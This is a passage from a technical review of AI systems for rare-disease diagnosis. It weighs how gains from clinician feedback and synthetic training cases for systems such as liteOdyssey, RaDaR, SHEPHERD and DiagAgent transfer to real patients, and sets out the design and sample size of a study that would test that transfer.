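Across the three groups, the number of correct first answers rose from 194 to 201 with the improved prompt, to 491 with the databases and to 621 with the last step. The last step accounted for 130 of the 427 additional correct answers, so about two-thirds of the gain appeared before the model received the clinicians' instructions.

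Even the last 30% is not purely the effect of clinician feedback, because that step also added purpose-built search tools, and its instructions included the expert's original workflow along with the later corrections. On the other hand, the third version used databases selected through PIHF, so its score may already reflect some of that work. The strict scoring probably also exaggerates the value of the databases, because a model without them has to recall OMIM numbers from memory. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the layers build on one another and that their separate contributions cannot be isolated.

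### Results on UDN patients

The real patients were 515 people whom the UDN had eventually diagnosed, with 447 different diagnoses. liteOdyssey received their clinical features but not their genetic findings. The researchers first ran PIHF on 50 of these patients to adapt the instructions. The adapted instructions add a step that separates typical from atypical cases and gives the atypical ones their own line of reasoning, while typical cases still follow the original instructions.

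Recall@1 was 16.7% for the unaided model and 20.4% for liteOdyssey, a gain of 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.8). Among the 465 patients held out from the adaptation, Recall@1 rose from 15.5% (72 patients) to 19.1% (89 patients). Recall@5 rose from 23.7% to 29.9%.

The small net gain is probably the difference between larger gains and losses. If the researchers calculated the interval in the usual way for paired results, its width implies that liteOdyssey corrected the first answer for roughly 43 of the 515 patients and made it wrong for about 24. Those losses would affect nearly 5% of patients, at least twice the rate on published cases.

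The evidence is also stronger that liteOdyssey places the causal gene in the top five than that it ranks the gene first. It ranked the gene first in 21.9% of patients, compared with 19.8% for the unaided model, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). It placed the gene in the top five in 33.8% of patients, compared with 28.5% for the unaided model, a statistically significant difference.

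Physicians then checked the answers for a sample of 120 patients without knowing which system had produced each one. Two physicians scored each list of diagnoses on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 for nothing close to 5 for the exact diagnosis. They agreed closely (a weighted kappa of 0.909, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a third physician settled the 66 of 240 scores on which they differed. With the sample weighted to represent all 515 patients, 31.8% of liteOdyssey's lists contained the exact diagnosis, compared with 26.6% of the unaided model's. These figures are higher than Recall@1 because the diagnosis could appear anywhere on the list.

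The physicians' scores make it unlikely that the gain was an artefact of using a language model as judge. They do not show whether clinicians preferred liteOdyssey's reasoning or proposed next steps, because the Bond scale measures only how close the list comes to the known diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues report, as an informal observation, that reviewers more often thought liteOdyssey's list could change the patient's work-up.

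### How much of the gain carried over

The retained gain from published cases to UDN patients is 3.7 / 32.8, or about 0.11. The confidence interval for the UDN gain alone would put it anywhere between 0.02 and 0.21. The choice of measure matters as well:

| Measure | Gain on published cases (points) | Gain on UDN patients (points) | Retained gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall@1, all cases | 32.8 | 3.7 | 0.11 |
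| Recall@1, held-out LIRICAL and UDN cases | 23.4 | 3.7 | 0.16 |
| The same, requiring the exact OMIM number | 21.2 | 4.9 | 0.23 |
| Recall@5, held-out LIRICAL and UDN cases | 20.9 | 6.2 | 0.30 |

LIRICAL is arguably the fairer comparison, since all the published development cases came from it. But less than a third of the gain carried over, even by the most favourable of these figures.

Percentage points can mislead when two groups start from different levels, so comparing odds is also useful. On published cases, the odds of a correct first answer rose from 0.36 to 1.46, an odds ratio of about 4.0. On UDN patients they rose from 0.20 to 0.26, a ratio of about 1.3. If the odds had quadrupled for UDN patients too, Recall@1 would have reached about 45%. A low starting point can't explain the small gain, because the unaided model did even worse on the 150 cases without an Orphanet match, where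 liteOdyssey gained 50 percentage points.

### Why 0.11 is not a clean measure of transfer

The most serious gap is that Nguyen and colleagues don't report testing the original instructions on UDN patients. The 3.7 points therefore combine whatever carried over from published cases with whatever was added by adapting the instructions to the 50 UDN patients. PIHF discards changes that worsen the development results, so if the adaptation had any effect, it probably helped. The retained gain without it would then be 0.11 or less.

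The adaptation does not seem to have helped much. By subtraction, liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first for about 16 of the 50 development patients, compared with 14 for the unaided model. The gain was this small even on the patients used to revise the instructions, so poor transfer to new patients can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the recorded features were often not enough to identify the disease. DeepRare was much more accurate when it also had exome data, and liteOdyssey had none for UDN patients.

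Ten of the 50 development diagnoses also appear among the held-out patients. One disease, ReNU syndrome, accounts for 25 of the 515 patients, and at least 24 of those were held out. The total held-out gain was 17 patients, so a rule that happened to help with a single disease could account for much of it.

The base models also differed, with GPT-5.4 used for the published cases and GPT-5.3 for the UDN patients. So small a version difference probably doesn't explain the loss of nearly nine-tenths of the gain, because the same instructions gave similar results on models of very different sizes.

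The databases are a more plausible reason for the drop. Alsentzer and colleagues found that most of a typical UDN patient's features have no known link to the causal gene, so a tool that looks up genes by their known features has much less information to use, however good the instructions are. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the layer-by-layer comparison on UDN patients, so the effect of the instructions there is unknown. On published cases, the last layer added about 12 points. Its retained gain would be about 0.3 if it also produced the entire 3.7-point gain on UDN patients, and zero if the databases produced all of that gain.

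Finally, the feedback came from published cases. Feedback on synthetic patients might carry over better or worse, but there is some reason to expect worse. Simulators usually draw a patient's features from the same kind of catalogue that liteOdyssey searches, so the lookup would work unusually well on synthetic patients. Clinicians correcting the system on them would see few of the failures that matter when a patient doesn't match the catalogue.

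### Reusable reasoning or skilled use of catalogues

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that PIHF turned expert reasoning into a procedure that works for new diseases and different models, and that the same process can adapt it to a difficult clinical setting. The results on unseen diseases support the first conclusion. The held-out UDN gain and the physicians' scores support the second, though only modestly. Nguyen and colleagues expect some instructions to be general and others to need local adjustment, and they call for prospective studies to find out which.

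A more sceptical reading, which fits the results better, is that the clinicians mainly taught the model to make good use of disease catalogues on cases the catalogues describe well. That would explain why database access accounted for so much of the benchmark gain, and why so little of that gain remained for patients with unusual features. The instructions still had some value, since seventeen more held-out patients had the right diagnosis at the top of the list, and standard work-up had failed to diagnose any of them. But the UDN had already diagnosed these patients, so the study cannot show that liteOdyssey would have helped them sooner.

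No independent group appears to have replicated the study as of December 2026. Nguyen and colleagues plan to release the instructions and the published cases, which would let others repeat the benchmark tests. The UDN records are private, so another group would need its own patients to repeat the clinical part. The original team could fill the largest gap more easily by running the unadapted instructions on the same 465 patients.

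## What happened when models trained on synthetic cases met real patients

liteOdyssey learned from clinicians but not from synthetic patients. Other systems have learned from synthetic patients without any clinician's preferences, and researchers have tried some of them on real records. These results concern an earlier link in the chain: whether the things a system learns about diseases from invented cases help it with people who have those diseases.

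Chen and colleagues' diagnostic language model, RaDaR, provides the clearest evidence because they also trained a smaller version on synthetic cases alone.

### How RaDaR learned

Chen and colleagues built RaDaR by training a general open model with 32 billion parameters on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. For each case, DeepSeek-R1, a model about 20 times larger, wrote a worked answer for RaDaR to imitate. A program checked whether DeepSeek-R1's first five diagnoses included the right disease. If they did not, the program supplied the diagnosis and had DeepSeek-R1 reason through the case again. DeepSeek-R1 therefore wrote some of the training answers after being given the diagnosis, which could make weak evidence look more convincing than it was.

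The second stage used DPO. RaDaR answered each of 4,750 cases four times, and the developers formed 14,250 pairs, each matching an answer that reached the right diagnosis with one that did not. The same automatic check chose the preferred answer in every pair, so RaDaR's results are not evidence about clinicians' preferences.

### Synthetic cases compared with published ones

To measure what the synthetic cases contributed, the researchers trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on different sets of cases. They tested these on published cases held out from training and counted an answer as correct if the right disease was among the first five. The version trained only on published cases scored 37.58%, and the version trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.08%.

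This does not mean that a synthetic case is as useful as a published one, since there were more than twice as many synthetic cases. The test also favored the synthetic cases. It included at most three cases of each disease, so a very rare disease counted almost as much as a more familiar one. The synthetic training set was similarly balanced, with about 30 cases per disease, while the published cases were concentrated in a small number of diseases. In a hospital, where some rare diseases are much more common than others, models trained on the published cases might have done better.

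Adding synthetic cases to the published ones raised accuracy by 7.31 percentage points on diseases that had no published cases in the training data. This result is more informative because the model had seen these diseases only in synthetic cases but was tested on descriptions of real patients. The gain was almost the same (7.32 points) for diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Synthetic cases raised the share of those diseases covered in training from 3.5% to 32.84%, so about two-thirds of them still had no training cases.

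Some of the improvement may have come from imitating DeepSeek-R1 rather than from learning facts about the diseases. The version with added synthetic cases was trained on about three times as many worked answers as the version without them. Orphanet lists no features for some diseases, so the generator could not produce cases of them, yet the synthetic-only version improved on those diseases too. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning transferred from other diseases, but the model may instead have become better at working through a case.

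The gain was largest for diseases with the fewest published cases, as one would expect if the synthetic cases taught the model about the diseases themselves. Better reasoning alone should have helped with all diseases by roughly similar amounts. A control model trained on the same number of extra synthetic cases, all of other diseases, would test this more directly.

### More cases per disease

The researchers also varied the number of synthetic cases per disease from 1 to 30. Accuracy roughly followed a power law:

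accuracy = a × n^b

where n is the number of synthetic cases per disease, a is a constant and b is the scaling exponent. The exponent was 0.082 on held-out published cases (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.095) and 0.056 on hospital records (0.013 to 0.100).

These exponents are small. Going from 1 to 30 synthetic cases per disease multiplies accuracy by 1.32 (30^0.082) on published cases and by 1.21 (30^0.056) on hospital records. Doubling the number of synthetic cases improves accuracy by about 6% and 4% respectively, in relative terms, so a model that scored 50% on hospital records would reach about 52%.

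The hospital exponent matters most for transfer because it links the amount of synthetic training directly to performance on real records. It is positive, which is encouraging, but imprecise. Its interval is consistent with a relative improvement of anywhere from 5% to 41% as the number of synthetic cases rises from 1 to 30. That interval also contains the whole interval for published cases, so it is unclear whether extra synthetic cases help less with hospital cases than with published ones. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and the generator would keep sampling from the same catalogue entries.

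### Results at four hospitals

Chen and colleagues then tested the full RaDaR model on 334 patients from three Chinese hospitals and one in Singapore. The table shows the share of patients whose correct disease was among the first five suggestions. It also includes Zhao and colleagues' system, DeepRare, which works mainly from HPO terms. DeepRare's scores are RaDaR's results minus the reported gaps between the two systems.

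| Hospital | Patients | Diseases | RaDaR, full text | RaDaR, HPO terms only | DeepRare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peking Union, Beijing | 211 | 152 | 66.92% | 35.07% | 32.23% |
| Xuanwu, Beijing | 35 | 18 | 72.57% | 28.57% | 37.14% |
| Xijing, Xi'an | 27 | 10 | 84.07% | 55.56% | 62.96% |
| KK Women's and Children's, Singapore | 61 | 42 | 48.08% | – | – |

RaDaR did well on full records. At Peking Union it beat both DeepSeek-R1 (61.80%), the much larger model it had learned from, and gpt-oss-120b (62.13%), an open model from OpenAI. RaDaR's published margin of error there is 0.35 points, but this covers only variation between repeated runs on the same patients. Including variation from the choice of patients would widen the margin to about 6 points at Peking Union and 14 at Xijing, so the ranking of the hospitals is not very informative.

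RaDaR's advantage over DeepRare depended on having the full text. With HPO terms alone, RaDaR was slightly better at Peking Union and slightly worse at the other two hospitals, where the differences were three patients and two. The researchers had to run DeepRare with one component missing and another reduced, so it may have been at a disadvantage. Developers who represent synthetic patients only as lists of HPO terms may be training their system for the kind of input on which even RaDaR performs poorly.

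The full model learned from both published and synthetic cases, so its hospital results also do not isolate the effect of the synthetic ones. The smaller models provide better evidence of that effect. Chen and colleagues report that the synthetic-only version performed comparably to the published-only version on three hospital datasets as well. Together with the scaling result, this is the study's most direct evidence that knowledge carries over from synthetic cases to real records.

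All 334 patients had a confirmed rare disease, so a tendency to name a rare disease for every patient would not have lowered the scores. Many of the diseases were probably not genetic, because only about a third of the patients in a related study at two of the hospitals had a genetic disease.

### Diagnoses that RaDaR listed before doctors suspected them

The related study followed 113 patients through successive hospital visits. At each visit, RaDaR received the record so far and could list up to ten diseases. Reviewers compared the first visit at which RaDaR listed the final diagnosis with the first at which doctors had recorded suspecting it.

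RaDaR listed the diagnosis earlier for 69 patients (61%) and at the same visit for 29, but did not list it in time for 15. The average lead was 1.62 visits, or 1.87 months (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 3.21). The lead was more than three months for 13 patients.

A list of ten diseases is an easier standard to meet than a doctor's written suspicion, and doctors may consider a disease for some time before writing it down. Nobody acted on RaDaR's lists, so the study does not show how many needless tests the wrong suggestions would have caused. Still, this comparison is closer to clinical use than a test on a single finished record, because RaDaR had to work with incomplete information.

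When RaDaR's list was wrong at one visit, each new imaging or procedure result raised the odds of a correct list at the next visit by about 15%. New symptoms, laboratory results and treatments had no significant effect. RaDaR's synthetic patients are generated from catalogued features and do not go through a series of visits and tests, so they provide little training in updating the list as results arrive.

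### Systems that rank genes and variants

SHEPHERD is a stricter test of synthetic training because its developers trained it only on simulated patients. They evaluated it on 465 diagnosed patients from the UDN, the same network in which liteOdyssey improved only slightly. Zitnik Lab reports that SHEPHERD could nominate the correct diagnosis for patients with novel genetic diseases and retrieve other patients with similar genetic conditions. This evaluation tests whether training on synthetic cases carries over to real patients, but it did not involve clinicians' preferences.

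Besides the simulated patients, SHEPHERD uses a large graph of known links between genes, diseases and clinical features. It learned from the simulated patients how to apply that graph to a particular patient, so its success does not depend only on how realistic the simulator is. The UDN was also a favourable place to test it, because the developers had tuned the simulator to UDN patients.

GeneT, a language model that looks for the causal variant, had 99% recall on its synthetic genomes. Its clinical evaluation used a different task and measure, so the two sets of results can't show how much of the gain on synthetic genomes carried over to real patients. AI-MARRVEL, another system that ranks variants, learned from diagnosed patients instead of synthetic cases. A fair comparison of the two approaches would require running both systems on the same patients with the same list of variants.

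### Practice in simulated clinics

RaDaR, SHEPHERD and GeneT receive information that somebody else has collected, but a doctor also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Three projects have used reinforcement learning to teach models these skills in simulated clinics, though they differ in how much of the patient is invented. In one of them, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained DiagAgent to order tests one at a time (*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*).

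| Project | What is simulated | What earns a reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *ResidencyRL* | The whole patient and the conversation | An AI judge's scores for diagnosis, management, communication and other skills |
| Qiu and colleagues | Test results for patients from real hospital records | The right diagnosis, a good choice of tests and finishing in time |
| *TrustMed-RL* | The consultation with a published patient | The right diagnosis, with more credit for reading the relevant reports |

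#### Wholly invented patients

The patients in *ResidencyRL* are the most synthetic. A language model wrote about 57,000 scenarios, mostly telehealth consultations covering 81 common presenting complaints. A second model played the patient, who might be vague, give one-word answers or hide a symptom. The researchers used GRPO to train Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, with this reward:

reward = 3 × (2/9 × diagnosis + 3/9 × management + 1/9 × (communication + documentation + history-taking + style)) − penalties

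An AI judge scores each skill from 0 to 1. A model that got 1 for diagnosis, 0.75 for management and 0.5 for each of the other four skills would earn 2.08 points. If it also missed a red flag in a scenario designed to test safety, it would lose 3 points and end up with −0.92.

The judge's scoring scheme draws on established ways of assessing doctors, so clinicians' standards influenced the training. But no clinician chose between the model's answers during training.

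The table shows how diagnostic performance changed. The first two rows give the share of cases in which an AI judge rated the diagnosis at least 4 out of 5, and the other two give accuracy.

| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New routine scenarios from the same generator | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| New safety scenarios from the same generator | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| AgentClinic, cases based on exam questions | 81.4% | 85.6% |
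| AgentClinic, cases based on real hospital records | 53.5% | 60.0% |

The hospital cases in AgentClinic, an outside benchmark with its own simulated patients, are the closest this study comes to real patients. The model got 13 more of the 200 hospital cases right after training, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). That p-value implies that training corrected about 30 diagnoses and turned about 17 correct ones wrong. The gain on exam-based cases was not significant either (p = 0.176).

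There is stronger evidence that training made the model more thorough. In the safety scenarios, the share of cases in which it failed to ask a critical question fell from 65.5% to 43.5%, and its rate of missed red flags fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. In a separate benchmark with three visits per patient, its communication score rose by 8.5 points, but its combined score for diagnosis and management rose by only 0.3.

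Clinicians noticed the same thing. In the blinded comparison of 97 simulated cases described earlier, they preferred the trained model's information-gathering 90.7% of the time and its diagnostic assessment 66.0% of the time. A habit of asking more questions may well carry over to real patients, since it depends little on the details of any one disease. But the clinicians made these choices after training ended, and they were judging simulated patients.

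Relying on one family of models is also a risk. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, played the patients, judged the results and were trained on the scores, so the same error about how patients behave could affect every step and go undetected. The researchers found that the judge was biased towards the trained model. They call transfer to real patient care "an open question" and say that prospective clinical studies are needed to answer it.

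#### Real patients with simulated test results

The invented part is smaller in the work of Qiu and colleagues. Hospital records contain results only for tests that doctors actually ordered, so a system that asks for a different test would get no answer. The researchers therefore trained a simulator on 114,239 records from MIMIC-IV, a public collection from a US hospital, to generate plausible results for any test. DiagAgent then practised on patients from the same collection. Its reward was

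reward = correct diagnosis + 0.5 × test F1 + time bonus

The first term is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The second uses an F1 score to compare the tests DiagAgent orders with a reference list drawn from the patient's real care. The time bonus is 0.1 for finishing within 12 turns. If DiagAgent orders six tests, three of which are among the four on the reference list, the F1 score is 0.6. It then earns 1.4 points with the right diagnosis and 0.4 with the wrong one.

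The researchers compared several ways of training the same 14-billion-parameter model, using 750 new patients with simulated test results:

| Training | Correct diagnosis | Test F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.93% | 19.70% |
| Imitation of all training cases | 47.60% | 39.74% |
| Brief imitation, then reward for diagnosis | 58.27% | 35.43% |
| The same, plus reward for choice of tests | 62.67% | 43.72% |

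Reinforcement learning produced more correct diagnoses than imitation, but when the reward covered only the diagnosis, it led to worse choices of tests. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues rewarded only the final class of a gene–disease pair, their system got better at classifying the pairs but not at gathering evidence for the classification.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of reinforcement learning, because only the versions trained that way had been trained with the simulator that also supplied patients' test results in the comparison. The simulator has access to each patient's diagnosis, so its results could match the disease slightly too closely. Its numerical results varied about 12% less than real ones, although three physicians found its output realistic, and a majority of them judged 95% of the sequences they reviewed consistent.

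A second test avoided this problem by giving DiagAgent the real results recorded for each patient. DiagAgent named the right diagnosis 87.87% of the time, about nine percentage points more than the next-best model. This is good evidence that training with simulated test results can produce a system that works on real ones. But the researchers did not repeat the comparison of training methods on this test, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to the score.

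DiagAgent's lead was smaller on cases from other sources than on MIMIC-IV patients, where it had beaten the next-best model by more than 10 points. On the outside cases, when it had to choose its own tests, it was right 63.84% of the time, compared with 60.12% for Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from Anthropic. About a third of the outside cases were synthetic.

Physicians also wrote marking schemes for 399 cases, again only for testing. DiagAgent scored higher than the other models, but when a patient had a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, it ordered the right tests and reached the diagnosis without calling for resuscitation or alerting the surgeons. Its reward gave no credit for either step.

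#### Published patients in a simulated consultation

*TrustMed-RL* is the only one of the three projects to focus on rare diseases. Besides interviewing the patient and ordering tests, the system has to obtain specialists' reports on any images. Its reward for cases with images is

reward = diagnosis score × (0.10 + 0.90 × √c)

where c is the share of the available image reports that it has obtained. A fully correct diagnosis earns 0.10 points with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1 with all of them. This discourages guessing, although it rewards obtaining a report whether or not the system uses it well.

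The system correctly diagnosed 24.7% of 2,500 evaluation cases after imitation training and 37.1% after reinforcement learning. When a correct answer also had to rest on at least half of the available test findings, accuracy was 18.8% and 32.5%, so the gain did not come from guessing with less evidence. Two physicians reviewed 200 correct diagnoses from the system trained with reinforcement learning and gave 83% of them at least 4 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported the answer. They did not review wrong diagnoses or compare the system with the version trained by imitation.

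The gain depended strongly on difficulty. The researchers had sorted the cases by whether any of several models could solve them. Accuracy rose by 13.8 points on the solvable cases (from 27.9% to 41.7%) and by 2.6 points on the others (from 7.6% to 10.2%). liteOdyssey's gain was also smaller on difficult cases, which came from real patients. Some of the drop in gain from easy to hard cases may therefore occur even when all the patients come from the same source.

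Reinforcement learning also made the system worse at noticing when the simulated clinic returned an image of the wrong part of the body. It caught 73.3% of these errors after imitation training but only 52.6% after reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the training signal for this task was too crude. They also warn that the two versions did not encounter exactly the same errors, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

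These results show that practice in a simulated consultation can improve performance on new published cases. The system also did well on other simulated benchmarks, but the researchers did not test it on raw clinical records.

### Why this evidence does not settle the question of preferences

Disease knowledge can carry over from synthetic cases to real patients. RaDaR's synthetic-only version and its scaling results on hospital records support this most directly, and SHEPHERD's evaluation on UDN patients also supports it. How much carries over is less certain, because most of these systems also had other sources of knowledge.

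Clinicians' preferences may not carry over in the same way, since a geneticist may want a more cautious answer for a real family. A system could learn a syndrome perfectly from synthetic patients and still present it poorly to the family.

The tests described here would rarely reveal that problem. Most of them scored whether the system named a known diagnosis, and few included cases where it should have withheld one. The clinicians in *ResidencyRL* judged whole consultations and strongly preferred the trained model, which suggests that an AI judge can capture some of what clinicians value. Their preference would be more relevant to transfer if they had also compared the two models on real patients' records.

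Developers have reasonable grounds for using synthetic cases to teach a system about diseases that rarely appear in published reports, with a program checking the diagnoses. There is not yet comparable evidence that synthetic cases can teach the system which answers geneticists would prefer for real patients.

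## What study would show that the training transfers

A direct test would train copies of one model in different ways and compare them on the same real patients. It needs four versions:

- an untouched version, with no further training
- a synthetic-preference version, trained on geneticists' choices between answers about synthetic patients
- a real-preference version, trained on the same number of choices about real patients
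- an answer-trained version, trained on the synthetic patients' correct diagnoses without any clinician's choices

### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What a difference on real patients would show |
| --- | --- |
| Synthetic-preference and untouched | The total effect of the synthetic training, with knowledge and preferences mixed together |
| Answer-trained and untouched | What the model learned about diseases from the synthetic cases |
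| Synthetic-preference and answer-trained | What the geneticists' choices add to knowing the right answers |
| Real-preference and untouched | Whether this kind of preference training helps real patients at all |
| Real-preference and synthetic-preference | What developers lose by using synthetic patients |

The most important comparison for developers is between the synthetic-preference version and the answer-trained one. If the synthetic-preference version doesn't do better, a program could have done the geneticists' work. Both versions should learn from the same synthetic patients, with the same algorithm and the same number of pairs. Otherwise the algorithm could explain the difference. In the infertility study, for example, a second pass of DPO ruined a model that had worked well after one. The pairs can't be identical, because a program can only choose when one answer is right and the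 other wrong, while a geneticist's choice is most useful when both answers name the same disease. With a larger budget, the study could add a fifth version trained on both signals, since a developer would probably deploy that one.

The version trained on clinicians' preferences about real patients is a check on the training method. If neither preference-trained version beats the one without preference training, the synthetic patients may not be the problem, because preference training didn't work with real patients either.

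Giving both versions the same number of choices doesn't ensure that the choices cover the same number of patients. Three thousand choices might come from 300 real patients, with ten pairs of answers each, or from 3,000 synthetic patients, with one pair each. To test realism alone, the developers should use 300 synthetic patients matched to the real ones by disease. But that removes the main advantage of synthetic patients, their abundance, so a developer deciding how to spend a geneticist's time would also want to compare the versions after equal hours of the geneticist's work.

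The same geneticists should judge answers for both real and synthetic patients, in random order. Their choices would then also show whether clinicians favour different answers when the patient is real.

Each version also needs several training runs, perhaps three, from different random starts. With only one run per version, a lucky run could look like a better method, and testing on more patients would not reveal the mistake.

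### Which cases to test on

All four versions should answer questions about new synthetic patients, published cases, real patients whose diagnosis is already known (retrospective cases), and real patients who are still under investigation (prospective cases). The synthetic test patients should come from a different generator than the training patients, so that a model can't score well by recognising patterns specific to the training generator.

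Testing on all four kinds of case would help show where any gain is lost. Suppose the synthetic-preference version beats the answer-trained one by 12 points on synthetic patients, 11 on published cases, 4 on retrospective cases and 3 on prospective ones. Most of the gain disappears between published cases and hospital records, which suggests that the problem is untidy records rather than the simulator's account of the diseases. The pattern wouldn't be proof, because the cases also differ in difficulty.

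The study should measure more than recall@1, because the geneticists' choices may improve the reasoning and the proposed next test without changing the first diagnosis. Geneticists who took no part in the training should compare the versions' answers on real records, without knowing which version produced which answer. This comparison takes fairly little work. If they prefer one version 60% of the time, about 195 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Ties don't count towards the 195, so the study would need about 390 patients if half the comparisons were ties.

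### How many patients the study needs

Comparing accuracy requires many more patients. Every version gives an answer for every patient, so the natural analysis is McNemar's test, which uses only the patients for whom one version is right and the other is wrong.

liteOdyssey's 3.7-point gain on UDN patients gives a starting point. The split estimated earlier, with about 43 patients gained and 24 lost, also fits the p-value of 0.027 that Nguyen and colleagues report. The two systems therefore differed on about 67 of the 515 patients, or 13.0%. The number of patients for a new study is

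n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² / g²

where d is the share of patients on whom the versions differ and g is the net gain. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. With d at 0.135 and g at 0.037,

n = (1.96 × 0.3674 + 0.84 × 0.3656)² / 0.00137 = 1.055 / 0.00137 ≈ 770

The answer depends much more on the gain than on how often the versions differ:

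| Net gain | Patients on whom the versions differ | Patients needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 20% | 155 |
| 3.7 points | 13% | 740 |
| 3.7 points | 13.5% | 770 |
| 3.7 points | 14% | 800 |
| 2 points | 8% | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 13% | 2,550 |

Nguyen and colleagues used the exact form of McNemar's test, which is a little stricter and would require about 50 more patients in the 3.7-point rows.

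The figure of 770 is a minimum. Nguyen and colleagues included every eligible patient without calculating a sample size, and 515 patients give only about 60% power to detect a gain of this size. When a study that small finds a significant gain, the estimate tends to be too high. liteOdyssey's gain also came from comparing a full system with an unaided model. The difference between two trained versions of one model could easily be smaller, and if it were 2 points, the study might need 2,550 patients.

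Showing that synthetic feedback is as good as real feedback also requires a large study. A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Suppose the researchers would accept a loss of up to 2 percentage points of accuracy, and the two versions are equally accurate but differ on 13% of patients. They would need about 2,550 patients to rule out a larger loss.

Even with 770 patients, the estimate of the retained gain would be rather uncertain. If the gain were 20 points on synthetic patients and 3.7 points on real ones, the retained gain would be 3.7/20, or about 0.19, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.31, counting only the uncertainty from the real patients.

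A large research centre might have enough retrospective cases. In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's Manton Center, estimates that about 2,000 of its 5,000 enrolled families still lack a diagnosis. Perhaps 3,000 therefore have one, although many of their cases will already have been published. Prospective cases are harder to collect. If about one patient in five receives a diagnosis, as in the exome study described earlier, researchers would have to enrol about 3,700 people to get 770 diagnoses.

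### Diseases with a handful of patients

No realistic study can show that the training helps with each rare disease. With five patients, even if the trained version is right for all five and the original for none, the exact p-value is 0.0625. A sixth patient would lower it to 0.031, but only if the trained version was right again and the original wrong.

The UDN patients show how restrictive this is. The 515 patients had 447 different diagnoses, and 25 of the patients had ReNU syndrome, so at most eight other diagnoses could have had six or more patients.

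Researchers therefore have to pool diseases, and they should choose the groups before they see any results. They could usefully group diseases by whether they appeared in the synthetic training cases, how common they are, and how many published cases exist. A positive result would mean that the training improves diagnosis on average for that group, though diagnosis of some diseases in the group could still get worse.

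Pooling patients creates a problem when many of them have the same disease, because a model that learns to recognise that disease can then diagnose all of them correctly. Researchers could limit the number of patients per disease, or repeat the analysis with every disease weighted equally.

### Making the test hard to pass by accident

The test records have to stop before anyone suspected the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues cut their hospital records just before the first mention of the diagnosis, but a doctor may have ordered a test for a particular gene weeks earlier, which would reveal the diagnosis. Two reviewers who haven't seen any model's output should choose the cut-off date, using referral letters and test orders as well as notes. The early notes also provide a benchmark. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues,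 2025) compared language models with historical clinical review, using whatever clinical information was available for each patient.

The study should also use real patients nobody has written about. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out that language models learn from vast amounts of open data, so it is doubtful that a public test case is new to them. A model with a search tool could also find the published report, as liteOdyssey might have done. Using unpublished records solves most of this problem, provided the researchers also block access to papers that came out after the cut-off date. The same article notes that a language model can give different answers to the same question, so each version should answer every case several times.

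The study should include some patients who are still undiagnosed, because they show whether a model has learned to name a disease regardless of the evidence. The model's suggestions for these patients are hard to score, since one that looks wrong today may turn out to be right. The researchers could log every suggestion, have experts review the strongest ones, and check the patients' records again after a fixed period, such as two years.

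For these patients and the others, the study should measure calibration and abstention. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. For abstention, suppose one version of the model names a disease for all of 100 patients and is right for 20, while another names a disease for only 40, is right for 18, and abstains on the rest. The first version has higher recall@1, but it gives 80 patients a wrong answer, compared with 22 for the second.

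Physicians who don't know which version wrote an answer should score a sample of the answers alongside the automated judge. In the UDN study, physicians agreed with the judge on 86% to 87% of high-confidence outputs and on fewer of the rest, so the automated scores were least dependable on the uncertain cases. Physicians can also find errors in the answer key. Catherine Brownstein of Boston Children's Hospital recalls an early test in which a model got 19 of 20 solved cases right. When her team looked into the other case, they found that the patient had two causal variants and that the model had identified both, while the team had been looking at only one.

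The study needs to report results by ancestry and hospital, but it will be too small to give precise results for most subgroups. If 77 of the 770 patients belong to one ancestry group, a measured gain of 3.7 points has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Detecting that gain within the group would take another 770 patients from it, so researchers need to recruit under-represented groups on purpose. At least one hospital should contribute nothing to the training, in case the models learn one hospital's way of writing notes.

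The researchers should publish their thresholds before running the test, including the smallest gain worth having, the number of newly wrong answers they would tolerate, and the confidence below which a model abstains. *TRIAGE* lists the choice of threshold among the details that papers on diagnostic AI often omit, along with missing data and subgroup results. With four versions and four kinds of case, one of the many possible comparisons will probably look good by chance, so the researchers should also name one main comparison in advance. Testing three main comparisons, with a standard correction, would raise the number of patients needed from 770 to about 1,030.

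### What it takes to confirm a diagnosis

Prospective patients' diagnoses aren't known in advance, so the investigators have to establish them. The reanalysis of 376 unsolved cases at Boston Children's Hospital, which *NEJM AI* published on 18 June 2026, shows how much work that takes.

The researchers gave each patient's features and filtered variants to o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI reasoning model. At least two team members reviewed each candidate under the ACMG/AMP rules and settled disagreements by consensus. A diagnosis required a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, as well as the laboratory confirmation and return to the family described earlier. OpenAI gives these results:

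| Group | Confirmed diagnoses | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early psychosis | 2 of 15 cases | 13.3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 of 100 cases | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 4 of 61 cases | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 2 of 200 cases | 1.0% |
| Total | 18 of 376 cases | 4.8% |

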